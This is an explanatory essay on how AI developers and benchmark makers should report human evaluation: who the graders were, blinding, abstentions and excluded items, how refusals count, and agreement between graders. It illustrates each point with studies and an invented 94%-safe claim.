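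If the researchers had instead hired five radiologists, checked their licences in state registers, and found that they also agreed on only 65% of the claims, that would be good evidence that the images are ambiguous, even with far fewer evaluators than 92. Having 92 evaluators didn't mean many readers per claim anyway, since each of the 1,295 claims in a second, larger check had only one. Verified specialists cost far more per hour and aren't always necessary. Another sample claim is that a diagram contains six repetitions of a block when it contains twelve, and a careful crowd worker can count those as well as a professor.

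Ansari and colleagues report the platform, the filters and the pay, and these criticisms are possible only because they do. They don't report the evaluators' training, the time spent per claim or how many of the 92 evaluators judged medical claims. A model card that repeated only the phrase "92 verified domain experts" would also leave out the platform, filters and pay.

### The people behind the answer key

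Many benchmarks use software, rather than human readers, to compare the model's responses with an answer key. These benchmarks still depend on the judgement of the people who write and check the key, so the same questions apply to those people.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test with 2,500 questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors whose questions made the final set could also become co-authors.

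Questions went to human reviewers only if several leading models answered them incorrectly or, on multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. Reviewers from Scale's Outlier platform, all with graduate degrees in their fields, then scored the questions against a rubric and gave the writers feedback. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers together approved or rejected the questions. The makers later paid people to report errors, and they finalised the set in April 2025 after removing confirmed errors and questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

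The process is well documented and the people are well qualified, but the first filter creates a serious problem by concentrating questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers correctly will still "fail" a question if the key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had wrong keys. Models would rarely give the same wrong answer as the writer, so nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The real share of wrong keys is unknown, but any filter of this kind increases it. The prizes didn't help, because they gave writers a reason to find questions that models got wrong.

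The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The benchmark's reviewers were poorly placed to catch these errors. According to the article, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

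Scale AI then ran its own check of questions in these subjects and found a lower error rate of 18%. That figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as wrong, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how they treated disagreement. Both auditors also had an interest in the result, since FutureHouse, though a non-profit, had its own literature-search agents to promote and Scale had a benchmark to defend. Even 18% is high for a test meant to measure the limits of expert knowledge, because a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82% in these subjects.

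Another team corrected the questions and retested models. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. The original benchmark had often marked good answers to those questions wrong. The team also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or its answer, so confidence may offer an easy way to choose which questions to recheck.

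The makers have since released revised versions. For HLE-Rolling, which is continually updated, they have corrected questions with help from outside experts and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index in October 2026.

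Correcting wrong answers in a benchmark raises the highest score a model can reach, while adding harder questions lowers scores. Scores on different versions therefore can't be compared directly, and a model card that reports a result on "Humanity's Last Exam" should give the version and its date.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* briefly describes cleaning the questions "with input from research communities". That sounds better than a few minutes of review, but how much better depends on how many people checked each question, what their fields were, how long they spent and how many answers they still dispute.

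### Privacy and the limits of credentials

Disclosing this much about evaluators could identify them. Few people are qualified to judge responses about nerve agents, and "a professor of toxicology in Zurich with a military background" may describe only one of them. Such people could face harassment, or approaches from someone who wants their knowledge. HEDS increases this risk for small panels because researchers who list characteristics such as age, gender and location also give the number of evaluators in each subgroup. With three graders, some subgroups will contain one person.

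The risk of identifying evaluators is real, but coarser descriptions can mostly address it. A developer can give ranges of experience for the whole panel and write "two universities and a poison centre" without naming them. STREAM's criterion on graders includes their institutional affiliation, but in a very small field the type of institution seems a reasonable substitute. If that is still too revealing, an outside party can check the names privately. Privacy is a poor reason for withholding the number of graders, their pay or the time they spent, since none of these would identify anyone. The offer of co-authorship to the exam's question writers suggests that some evaluators also want public credit.

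Critics can also object that credentials don't guarantee good judgement, and Humanity's Last Exam supports that objection. Many of its answers were wrong, even though highly qualified people wrote the questions and reviewers with graduate degrees in the right fields checked them. The incentives and the time limit probably caused more of the errors than any lack of knowledge did. Credentials are more useful for ruling people out, because a panel with no training in toxicology or chemistry probably can't grade these responses.

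Developers can supplement credentials with evidence of performance. One of the quality checks in HEDS is to include items that researchers already know to be good or bad and see whether evaluators score them correctly. A developer could mix 20 such responses in with the others and report how many each evaluator got right. However, the developer decides which of these responses count as dangerous. If it defines danger too narrowly and drops the evaluators who disagree, the remaining panel will be lenient but have excellent test results. An outsider should therefore write the test items, or at least review them.

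### The example with its experts described

With a full description of the experts, the invented claim might read:

> Three toxicologists judged 94% of 200 high-risk responses safe. All have doctorates in toxicology, which we confirmed with their universities, and 8 to 20 years of laboratory experience. None has worked on chemical weapons. We invited 14 members of a professional society; five volunteered, and we drew three by lot. They work at two universities and a poison centre. One did paid consulting for us last year. The other two have never worked for us, and none of the three owns shares in an AI company. We paid them $150 an hour, regardless of their verdicts. After three hours of training with 20 practice responses, each of them read all 200 responses, spending about 12 minutes on each. Two of our employees wrote the grading rubric, and a fourth toxicologist, from outside the company,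 reviewed it.

Readers can check the figures against each other. Grading 200 responses at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours, a plausible working week. Including training, the three graders would cost a little under $20,000, which is a small amount for a company that trains frontier models.

The description also lets critics discount the consultant's scores or ask how the two employees defined "safe". The lack of weapons experience is the most serious weakness. If some of the 200 responses concern how to spread a poison over a wide area, a toxicologist may know how harmful the poison is but be unable to tell whether the method would work. The developer would then need a different specialist to evaluate those responses, and should report the results for them separately.

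## Blinding evaluators and showing that it worked

Well-qualified graders can still be biased. If the three toxicologists know that the developer's new model wrote all 200 responses and that its launch depends on their verdicts, they may read an ambiguous answer more generously. Blinding keeps this kind of information from them.

### What to hide from graders

A developer can hide at least six things:

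- Whether a person or a model wrote the response. Some tests include human answers for comparison, and graders who distrust AI may mark the model's answers down.
- Which model wrote it. Graders may favour their employer's model, or one with a good reputation.
- The test condition, such as whether the model's safeguards were on. Graders may look harder for danger if they know the safeguards were off.
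- The expected result, including the previous model's score and the score the developer needs.
- Other graders' scores. Graders who can see them may drift towards each other, and their agreement then means little.
- The automated grader's score. If people see it before they check a response, they may defer to it and make the automated grader look more accurate than it is.

A first score can strongly influence a second one. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), ten cardiologists reviewed 3,495 heart ultrasounds. Each came with an initial estimate, from an AI or a sonographer, of the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out per beat. The cardiologists could change this estimate. Their final figures differed by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points from the initial estimate, and by 6 to 7 points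 from the figure a cardiologist had reached independently when the scan was first done.

A developer that writes only "blinded" could mean any of the six. Its graders might not know which model wrote a response, yet see each other's scores in a shared spreadsheet. The word also leaves out the method, which some medical trials still omit. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they maintained it.

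Presenting responses in random order also helps. If all the old model's responses come first, graders will probably notice when the style changes, and their strictness may also change over time. In a careful version of this, *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* randomized whether the chatbot's reply was answer A or answer B for each question, and didn't tell graders that either answer came from an AI. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, a study of exam questions for nurses, used one random sequence for all graders. This is simpler, but all the graders reach the same questions when they are tired.

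Someone has to know which response is which, and that person shouldn't grade. The people who chose the prompts or ran the model shouldn't grade either, since they may remember individual responses. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, hid the models' names from the two people who graded 6,600 responses in English and Chinese. However, one grader had translated the questions and the other had checked the translations. A large difference in accuracy between the languages might have reflected badly on their work, and the study found no significant overall difference.

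### Evidence that knowledge biases judgement

The most direct evidence comes from medical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors recorded 984 treatment failures, 26% fewer than the 1,335 recorded by blinded assessors. The gap was larger among patients who received the experimental treatment (35%) than in the comparison groups (18%). On average, unblinded assessment exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

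In the median trial, reclassifying only 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, so graders can agree most of the time and still produce a biased result.

If unblinded graders were as lenient towards the 200 responses as these assessors were towards experimental treatments, blind graders would record about 18 failures instead of 12. The pass rate would fall only from 94% to 91%, but the number of unsafe responses recorded would rise by 50%.

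Every trial in the comparison had at least one other possible problem, such as one assessor examining a wound while the other saw only a photograph. Results also varied widely, and in six of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones. Still, later reviews by the same group found a similar bias with other outcomes. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales and by 27% when the outcome was the time until an event.

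Studies that compare different trials with each other give less support for blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, 2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials on the same medical questions. For subjective outcomes that an observer judged, the ratio between their results was 1.01, where 1 means no difference (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials for the harms of drugs, which is relevant because safety graders also judge harm.

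These null results deserve some weight, but trials with blinded assessors may differ from other trials in many ways, and those differences can hide a bias. Most of these differences disappear when blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore treats evidence from within trials as more certain than evidence from comparisons between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that researchers keep blinding. AI developers have even more reason to do so, since deleting a model's name from a text is much easier than hiding a surgical scar.

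In an experiment with language models, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people recruited through Prolific each used one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Participants first saw a page that described their model accurately, as a stronger member of its family, or as a weaker one, with 54 people in each group. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might have read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating an image, writing a message about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters.

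Before the tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read an unflattering one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's actual capability. Changes in people's ratings were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt, but not to the quality of their work.

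That last result is less certain than it looks, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and ratings. The participants were also crowd workers giving a general impression of a model, and expectations probably have less influence on experts who mark single responses against a rubric. Still, the experiment shows that a model's name and description can shift people's opinions of it, which is enough reason to hide them from evaluators.

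### When the text gives the source away

Deleting the model's name may not be enough to blind evaluators, because its answers can have a recognisable length, layout or phrasing. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared answers from ChatGPT and from physicians to 70 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. They removed giveaway sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and presented each pair of answers in random order. To check whether these steps worked, they also measured how often the three graders could identify ChatGPT's answers.

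The graders also co-wrote the study. They rated the physicians' answers higher, and the ranking is probably right because they found more factual errors in ChatGPT's. But if they recognised ChatGPT's answers, some of the gap could reflect their opinion of chatbots.

Language can also unblind graders. Wu and colleagues' graders could see whether a response was in English or Chinese, which was one of the differences under study. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some models have a recognisable style. They argue that the number of responses made individual models hard to identify, but grading so many might equally have helped the graders learn each model's style.

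Developers can remove some clues by putting every response in the same template. Heavier editing is risky because a paraphrase could lose the detail that makes a response dangerous.

A developer can test whether the blinding worked by asking graders to guess the source of each response. The nursing researchers asked only after the graders had rated quality, so that the question couldn't influence the ratings. By contrast, in *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists had to say whether an AI had produced the material first and then make their own diagnosis, so they could have been thinking about the source while diagnosing.

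Graders sometimes do little better than chance at telling AI answers from human ones. In *Assessment of Large Language Model Performance*, they correctly identified the writer of 36 of 68 exam answers (53%) as a student or an AI. An average can hide differences between cases. Participants in *When ELIZA meets therapists* recognised therapists' replies 56% of the time overall, but 78% of the time for one case and 39% for another.

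### Bang's blinding index

Graders who can't tell should be able to say so, which makes a simple percentage of correct guesses hard to interpret. Bang's blinding index, introduced in 2004 and named after the biostatistician Heejung Bang, takes these answers into account:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / (right + wrong + "don't know")

The index runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and 0 means random guessing. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives 0.2 as a strict cutoff for successful blinding and 0.3 as a looser one, but describes both as ad hoc.

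Suppose the developer mixes its 200 responses with 200 from its previous model and asks the graders which model wrote each one. For simplicity, the graders agree on one guess per response. For the new model's 200 responses, they guess correctly for 130, guess incorrectly for 40 and answer "don't know" for 30. The index is (130 − 40) / 200 = 0.45. If the guesses are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.56, so even the lower end is above the looser cutoff.

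Readers also need the index for the previous model before concluding that the graders could tell the models apart, because the graders may have named the new model whenever they were in doubt. If they also attributed 130 of the previous model's responses to the new one, and correctly identified only 40, the second index would be −0.45 and their guesses would contain no information about which model wrote each response. If the second index were also about 0.45, the graders could recognise the models. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who received the real treatment guessed correctly, for an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham treatment also thought it was real.

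The wording of the question also affects the index. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* argues that researchers can get more "don't know" answers by suggesting that people choose this option unless they are quite sure. With that instruction, the same graders might be right 60 times, wrong 10 times and unsure 130 times, which would lower the index to 0.25 even though they recognised the model just as well. Developers should therefore publish the question and all three counts along with the index.

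The trial by He and colleagues is an example of good blinding. The AI could have marked every heartbeat in a scan, but the researchers had it mark only one so that its work would look like a sonographer's. The cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of the scans, wrongly for 24%, and were unsure about 43%. The blinding index was below 0.1 for both the AI and the sonographers.

A high index means that graders recognised the model, but they may have scored it fairly anyway. The developer can investigate by grouping their verdicts according to which model they guessed. Suppose they passed 126 of the 130 responses they had correctly attributed to the new model (97%) and 62 of the other 70 (89%). Leniency towards the new model could explain the difference, but so could stock refusals, which are safe and easy to recognise. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison without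 them. He and colleagues also split their results by guess. The cardiologists made smaller corrections to the AI's estimates whichever source they guessed, but the difference was clearest when they were unsure.

### The Alberta tool's item on blinding

The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool: Risk of Bias (AQAT:RoB) has a blinding item that would suit model cards. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues designed the tool for studies in which people evaluate language models' answers to medical questions, and they describe it in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (2026). A panel of 19, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient partners, rated a draft. Four physicians then tried the tool on 16 studies, with two rating each study. Their ratings matched 86% of the time (kappa 0.70).

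Users of the tool rate nine possible sources of bias as low, high or unclear risk. For blinding, they look for a description of every measure used to keep evaluators and researchers from knowing where an answer came from, and for evidence of whether those measures worked. Ye and colleagues warn that a model's style can reveal its answers despite simple blinding, and suggest asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answers. Users of the tool would rate a study described only as "blinded" as unclear risk.

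This is more demanding than STREAM, under which a developer needs to state only whether grading was blind. The Alberta item covers only the source of the answer, however, so a developer should add the other things it hid. For the invented claim, the result might read:

> We mixed the 200 responses with 200 from our previous model, in a different random order for each grader. An employee who did no grading removed the models' names and put every response in the same format. Graders did not know which model wrote a response, what safeguards it had, how the previous model had scored, or what the other graders and our automated grader had decided. They knew that we had commissioned the work and wanted to release a model. After scoring everything, they guessed which model wrote each response. For the new model, they were right about 130, wrong about 40 and unsure about 30 (blinding index 0.45).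 For the previous model, they were right about 120, wrong about 50 and unsure about 30 (blinding index 0.35). They passed 126 of the 130 new-model responses they recognised and 62 of the other 70.

Readers can see that the blinding failed and take the 94% less seriously. Grading the extra 200 responses would cost about $18,000 at the pay and speed in the earlier example, and it would also give the developer a direct comparison with its previous model.

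### When blinding is impossible

Red teamers who spend days attacking a model usually know which model it is, and they may need to know which safeguards they are trying to defeat. A developer shouldn't call such work blinded. It should explain why blinding was impossible, what the red teamers knew, and what the developer told them about the model before they began.

What evaluators are told about a model could affect how they work. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they had a strong model sent more and shorter messages in the letters task than people who thought they had a weak one, who worked with the model more collaboratively. This task always came last, so the difference may have grown with time rather than depended on the task. A red teamer who has heard that the safeguards are excellent might likewise try different attacks or give up sooner.

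Morabito and colleagues recommend measuring people's expectations when an evaluation can't hide the model's identity. Each red teamer could estimate the chance of getting a dangerous response before starting, and the developer could publish these estimates beside the results. If all the red teamers expected to fail and then did, readers might wonder how hard they tried.

Part of the red teaming can still be blind. After the red teamers finish, other people can grade the transcripts without knowing which model wrote the responses or whether the red teamer considered the attack a success. To compare two versions of a model, the developer can give red teamers both under code names. The red teamers may well work out which version is which, so the developer should also ask them to guess.

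## Abstentions, exclusions and what the percentage is a percentage of

Even well-qualified, properly blinded graders will find some responses they can't score. Suppose the developer behind the invented claim drew 250 high-risk responses at random, and the graders marked 50 of them "cannot judge". They scored the other 200 and passed 188. The statement that experts judged 94% of 200 responses safe would still be true, but readers couldn't tell from it that a fifth of the sample was missing.

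A percentage depends on its denominator, the number of items it is a percentage of. Graders can shrink the denominator by declining to score a response (an evaluator abstention), and the developer can shrink it by excluding items because graders disagreed or a question turned out to be ambiguous. The model can also refuse or say that it doesn't know (a model abstention), and the developer has to decide how to count that. Evaluator abstentions, exclusions and model abstentions each need their own rule.

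| What affects the denominator | Rule to disclose | When to fix the rule | Counts to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator abstention | Whether graders could choose "cannot judge", on what grounds, and how abstentions enter the percentage | Before grading starts | Abstentions per grader and per response, with reasons |
| Dropped items | What makes a question ambiguous or a disagreement final, and who decides | Before anyone sees the results | Items dropped for each reason, and the verdicts on them |
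| Model abstention | Whether a refusal or an "I don't know" is a success, a failure or neither, and what instructions the model had about declining | Before the model runs | Refusals and "I don't know" answers, separately from other answers |

### When graders can't judge

In the example, graders passed 188 of the 200 responses they judged (94%) and abstained on the other 50. The safe rate for all 250 responses must therefore be between 75.2% (188 of 250), if every abstention counts as unsafe, and 95.2% (238 of 250), if every abstention counts as safe.

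A developer that leaves out the abstentions is in effect assuming that 94% of them, or 47 of the 50, are safe. This is why the published figure is so close to the top of the range. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for 188 out of 200 runs from about 90% to 97%. It doesn't reveal the problem because it accounts only for random variation in which responses were sampled.

Graders rarely abstain at random, so the assumption is less reasonable than it would be if a spreadsheet had lost a random fifth of its verdicts. Toxicologists who have never worked on chemical weapons will abstain most often on responses about spreading a poison over a wide area, which are also among the most dangerous. Long, unusual instructions are also harder to assess than stock refusals, which graders can easily pass. Some graders may also choose "cannot judge" to avoid having to defend an "unsafe" verdict. If 30% of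 the 50 unjudged responses are unsafe, five times the rate among the rest, the number of unsafe responses rises from 12 to 27 and the safe rate falls to 89.2%.

Heart scans have a similar problem. Coronary CT angiography uses X-ray images to look for narrowed arteries, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that some images are unreadable, especially where the vessels contain calcium deposits. Calcium tends to build up in diseased arteries, so the unreadable scans aren't a random selection either. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which covers candidates for heart valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were impossible to evaluate. Accuracy was 87% with those vessels left out and 66% with them included.

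The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. The study's percentages are consistent with counting all 78 unreadable vessels as diseased, which would have been wrong for about 70 of them. Counting every "cannot judge" as unsafe could be just as inaccurate.

Some medical researchers go further and count an unreadable scan as an error whatever the patient turns out to have, an approach known as "intention to diagnose". *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* uses it as a deliberate worst case. The approach may be too harsh. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-analysed 26 studies of these scans with a statistical model that allowed for the unreadable ones. Most of the model's estimates were close to those obtained by excluding unreadable scans, while intention to diagnose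 gave lower estimates.

Exclusion sometimes does little harm, but the heart researchers were much better placed to find out. Their patients also had conventional angiography, a more reliable test that showed which arteries were narrowed. A developer has nothing comparable unless it pays someone better qualified, such as a chemical weapons specialist, to read the 50 responses. If it can't do that, it should publish 75.2% and 95.2% along with the 94%.

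With several graders per response, the developer also has to say how many abstentions make a response unjudged. If three graders each abstain on 10% of responses, independently of one another, at least one will abstain on 27% of responses, but two or more will abstain on less than 3%. Abstention counts for each grader are also useful, because a grader who abstains on 40% of responses when the others abstain on 5% is probably applying a different standard or lacks some relevant knowledge.

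### "Cannot judge" or a forced choice

A developer could prevent abstentions by making graders choose between "safe" and "unsafe". The denominator would stay at 250, but some verdicts would be guesses, and readers couldn't tell which.

How much these guesses matter depends on how close the decision is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), which covers how to check automated grading when more than one rating is defensible, includes a case study of 200 online comments, each called toxic by between 10% and 50% of its raters. The study models what happens if some of the raters who picked "No/Unsure" actually considered the comment toxic. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic and the verdict requires half, moving just one in six of the other raters to "toxic" changes the result. The "No/Unsure" option is also an example of what to avoid, since it combines raters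 who found a comment harmless with raters who couldn't tell.

Some evidence supports offering graders a separate "unsure" option. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research that the option doesn't encourage graders to avoid effort and that it helps identify items that are inherently hard or ambiguous. Models tend to struggle with the same items. The study's own annotators looked at images of digits and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Like forced choice, this format gets people to consider every option separately instead of ticking the first that seems to fit. The study excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks.

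*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) describes an earlier experiment in which letting crowd workers say "unsure" improved label quality. It also points out that workers will guess unless they earn money for an honest "unsure", so the same budget buys fewer labels. At the experts' pay and speed described earlier ($150 an hour and 12 minutes per response), three graders who all abstain on 50 responses cost $4,500 and produce no verdicts.

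This research involved digits and crowd work, and experts reading about poisons may behave differently. They may be more willing to admit ignorance, or less willing if their reputation depends on seeming competent. Still, the drawback is small compared with the risk of hiding doubts about dangerous responses, and a developer can get most of the benefit of both methods by letting graders choose "cannot judge", asking them why, and then asking which way they lean. The developer can use these guesses to publish a third estimate between the two bounds, as long as it keeps them separate from the firm verdicts.

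### Dropping questions and responses

Some items should be dropped. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) present a test of factual knowledge built by Artificial Analysis. They checked its questions for ambiguity before scoring any models on the finished set. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so they narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They removed a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price, apparently because no rewording would have fixed it.

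Dropping items after seeing the results is riskier. Suppose the developer reviews the 12 unsafe responses, decides that the prompts behind five of them were ambiguous, and excludes those five. The safe rate rises from 94% to 188 out of 195, or 96.4%. Each decision may be defensible, but nobody re-examined the 188 responses that passed, and some of their prompts were probably just as ambiguous. To fix this, someone who doesn't know the verdicts can check all 200 prompts for ambiguity.

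Responses are also dropped when graders disagree about them. In STREAM's model answer on grading, 7% of responses are dropped for this reason. If 94% of the remaining responses were safe, the rate for all responses could be anywhere from 87.4% to 94.4%.

An exclusion rule can also lower scores. CritPt v2, a physics test, has 70 problems. Its hard subset excludes the 30 that seven frontier models all solved in five out of five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 scores 71% on the full test but 50% on the subset. Because the rule is public, readers can see why the scores differ.

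The same document has good examples of fixed denominators. In GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, each model makes five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the score is always out of 500. Errors and missing attempts count as zero. For HLE-Diamond, a model that can't process images still gets a score out of all 1,000 questions, including the 272 with a picture. This penalizes models without vision, but it prevents them from improving their percentages by skipping the picture questions.

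### When the model says it doesn't know

In AA-Omniscience, models answer short factual questions without tools. They are told to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. An automated grader then puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

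Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures from these counts, where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 236 incorrectly, declines the other 164, and gives no partially correct answers. Its accuracy is 60% and its index is 36.4. It got 72% of the 836 questions it attempted right. Its hallucination rate is 236 out of 400, or 59%, although it answered only 23.6% of all the questions incorrectly.

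GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort also had a hallucination rate of 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. At the start of that month, the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

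A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September, before the current version, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues concede that its score on the index, also 0, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. Vague answers also lower the rate, because a partially correct answer adds to the denominator without counting as a hallucination.

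Readers therefore need the accuracy too. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and scored 46 on the index (now called the Net Score), so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54. That score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon looks safer otherwise.

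Hallucination rates are also hard to compare when the question set changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that were public, added new ones and corrected others. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on the revised test is 59%, but the firm warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so these figures can't show whether the newer model guesses more.

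### When a refusal is a success

Refusing to give a recipe for a nerve agent counts as a success in a test of safeguards, but refusing to answer a question about contract law earns nothing in a test of accuracy, even if the cause is a filter rather than a lack of knowledge. Artificial Analysis notes that a model's score may fall slightly when every available service for running it blocks a question.

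Refusals are most misleading in tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model with its safeguards on refuses 40 of 100 questions about pathogens and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 54% if refusals count as wrong answers, but 90% on the questions it attempted. Someone who got around the safeguards might get the other 40 answered too. McCaslin and colleagues call it selective reporting when a developer publishes results only for models with safeguards applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak.

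The invented claim is about safeguards, so refusals belong among the safe responses, but the developer should say how many there were. If 120 of the 188 safe responses were refusals, the model answered only 80 of the requests that graders judged, and 68 of those answers (85%) were safe. Readers also need to know how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on this test.

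### A flow diagram for graded responses

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard from medical research, lists indeterminate results (item 15) and missing data (item 16) separately. The distinction is also useful for grading. A "cannot judge" is an indeterminate result and may be a sign of danger, while a response that nobody opened because time ran out is missing data and is more likely to be an accident.

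Under item 19, authors draw a diagram of how participants moved through the study. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a dental guideline, recommends that the diagram show the number of indeterminate results, missing data and other departures from the plan. With responses in place of patients, the invented study might look like this:

```
2,000 responses generated
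  |
  |--> 1,750 not drawn in the random sample
  v
250 responses sent to graders
  |
  |--> 50 "cannot judge"
  |       31 outside the graders' expertise
  |       12 too little detail to tell
  |        7 on the border between safe and unsafe
  |--> 0 missing verdicts
  |--> 0 dropped as ambiguous or after disagreement
  v
200 responses judged
  |
  |--> 188 safe (120 refusals, 68 answers)
  |--> 12 unsafe

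Safe, of those judged:              94.0%
Safe, if abstentions are unsafe:    75.2%
Safe, if abstentions are safe:      95.2%
```

The 31 abstentions for lack of expertise suggest that the panel needed another specialist, which readers couldn't have learned from the 94% or the graders' doctorates. Reporting the zeros is useful too, because without a line for dropped responses, readers can't tell whether there were none or the developer didn't report them.

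Researchers often fail to keep or publish such counts. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* includes a sample flow chart that falls short of a full STARD diagram because no data on withdrawals or uninterpretable results were available from the study it used. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 papers in one radiology journal from 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% explained how they handled indeterminate results. A developer has less excuse than a hospital, where patients move away or miss appointments, because the developer has all its responses in a file and can count those marked "cannot judge" with a single spreadsheet formula.

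## Measuring and reporting agreement between graders

Even if graders score every response, they can contradict each other. Suppose two toxicologists, A and B, each read all 200 responses in the invented study, and each marks 12 of them unsafe. The developer could truthfully report that both experts judged 94% of the responses safe. However, they mostly flagged different responses:

| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
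|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A: safe | 8 | 180 | 188 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

Graders A and B agree on 184 of 200 responses, but both label only four responses unsafe. The unsafe rate is 2% if both graders must flag a response, 6% using either grader's labels alone, and 10% if one flag is enough. The 95% confidence interval for the 6% rate (12 of 200) runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, using Wilson's method, a standard one for percentages. The 2% rate falls outside this interval because the interval doesn't account for disagreement between graders.

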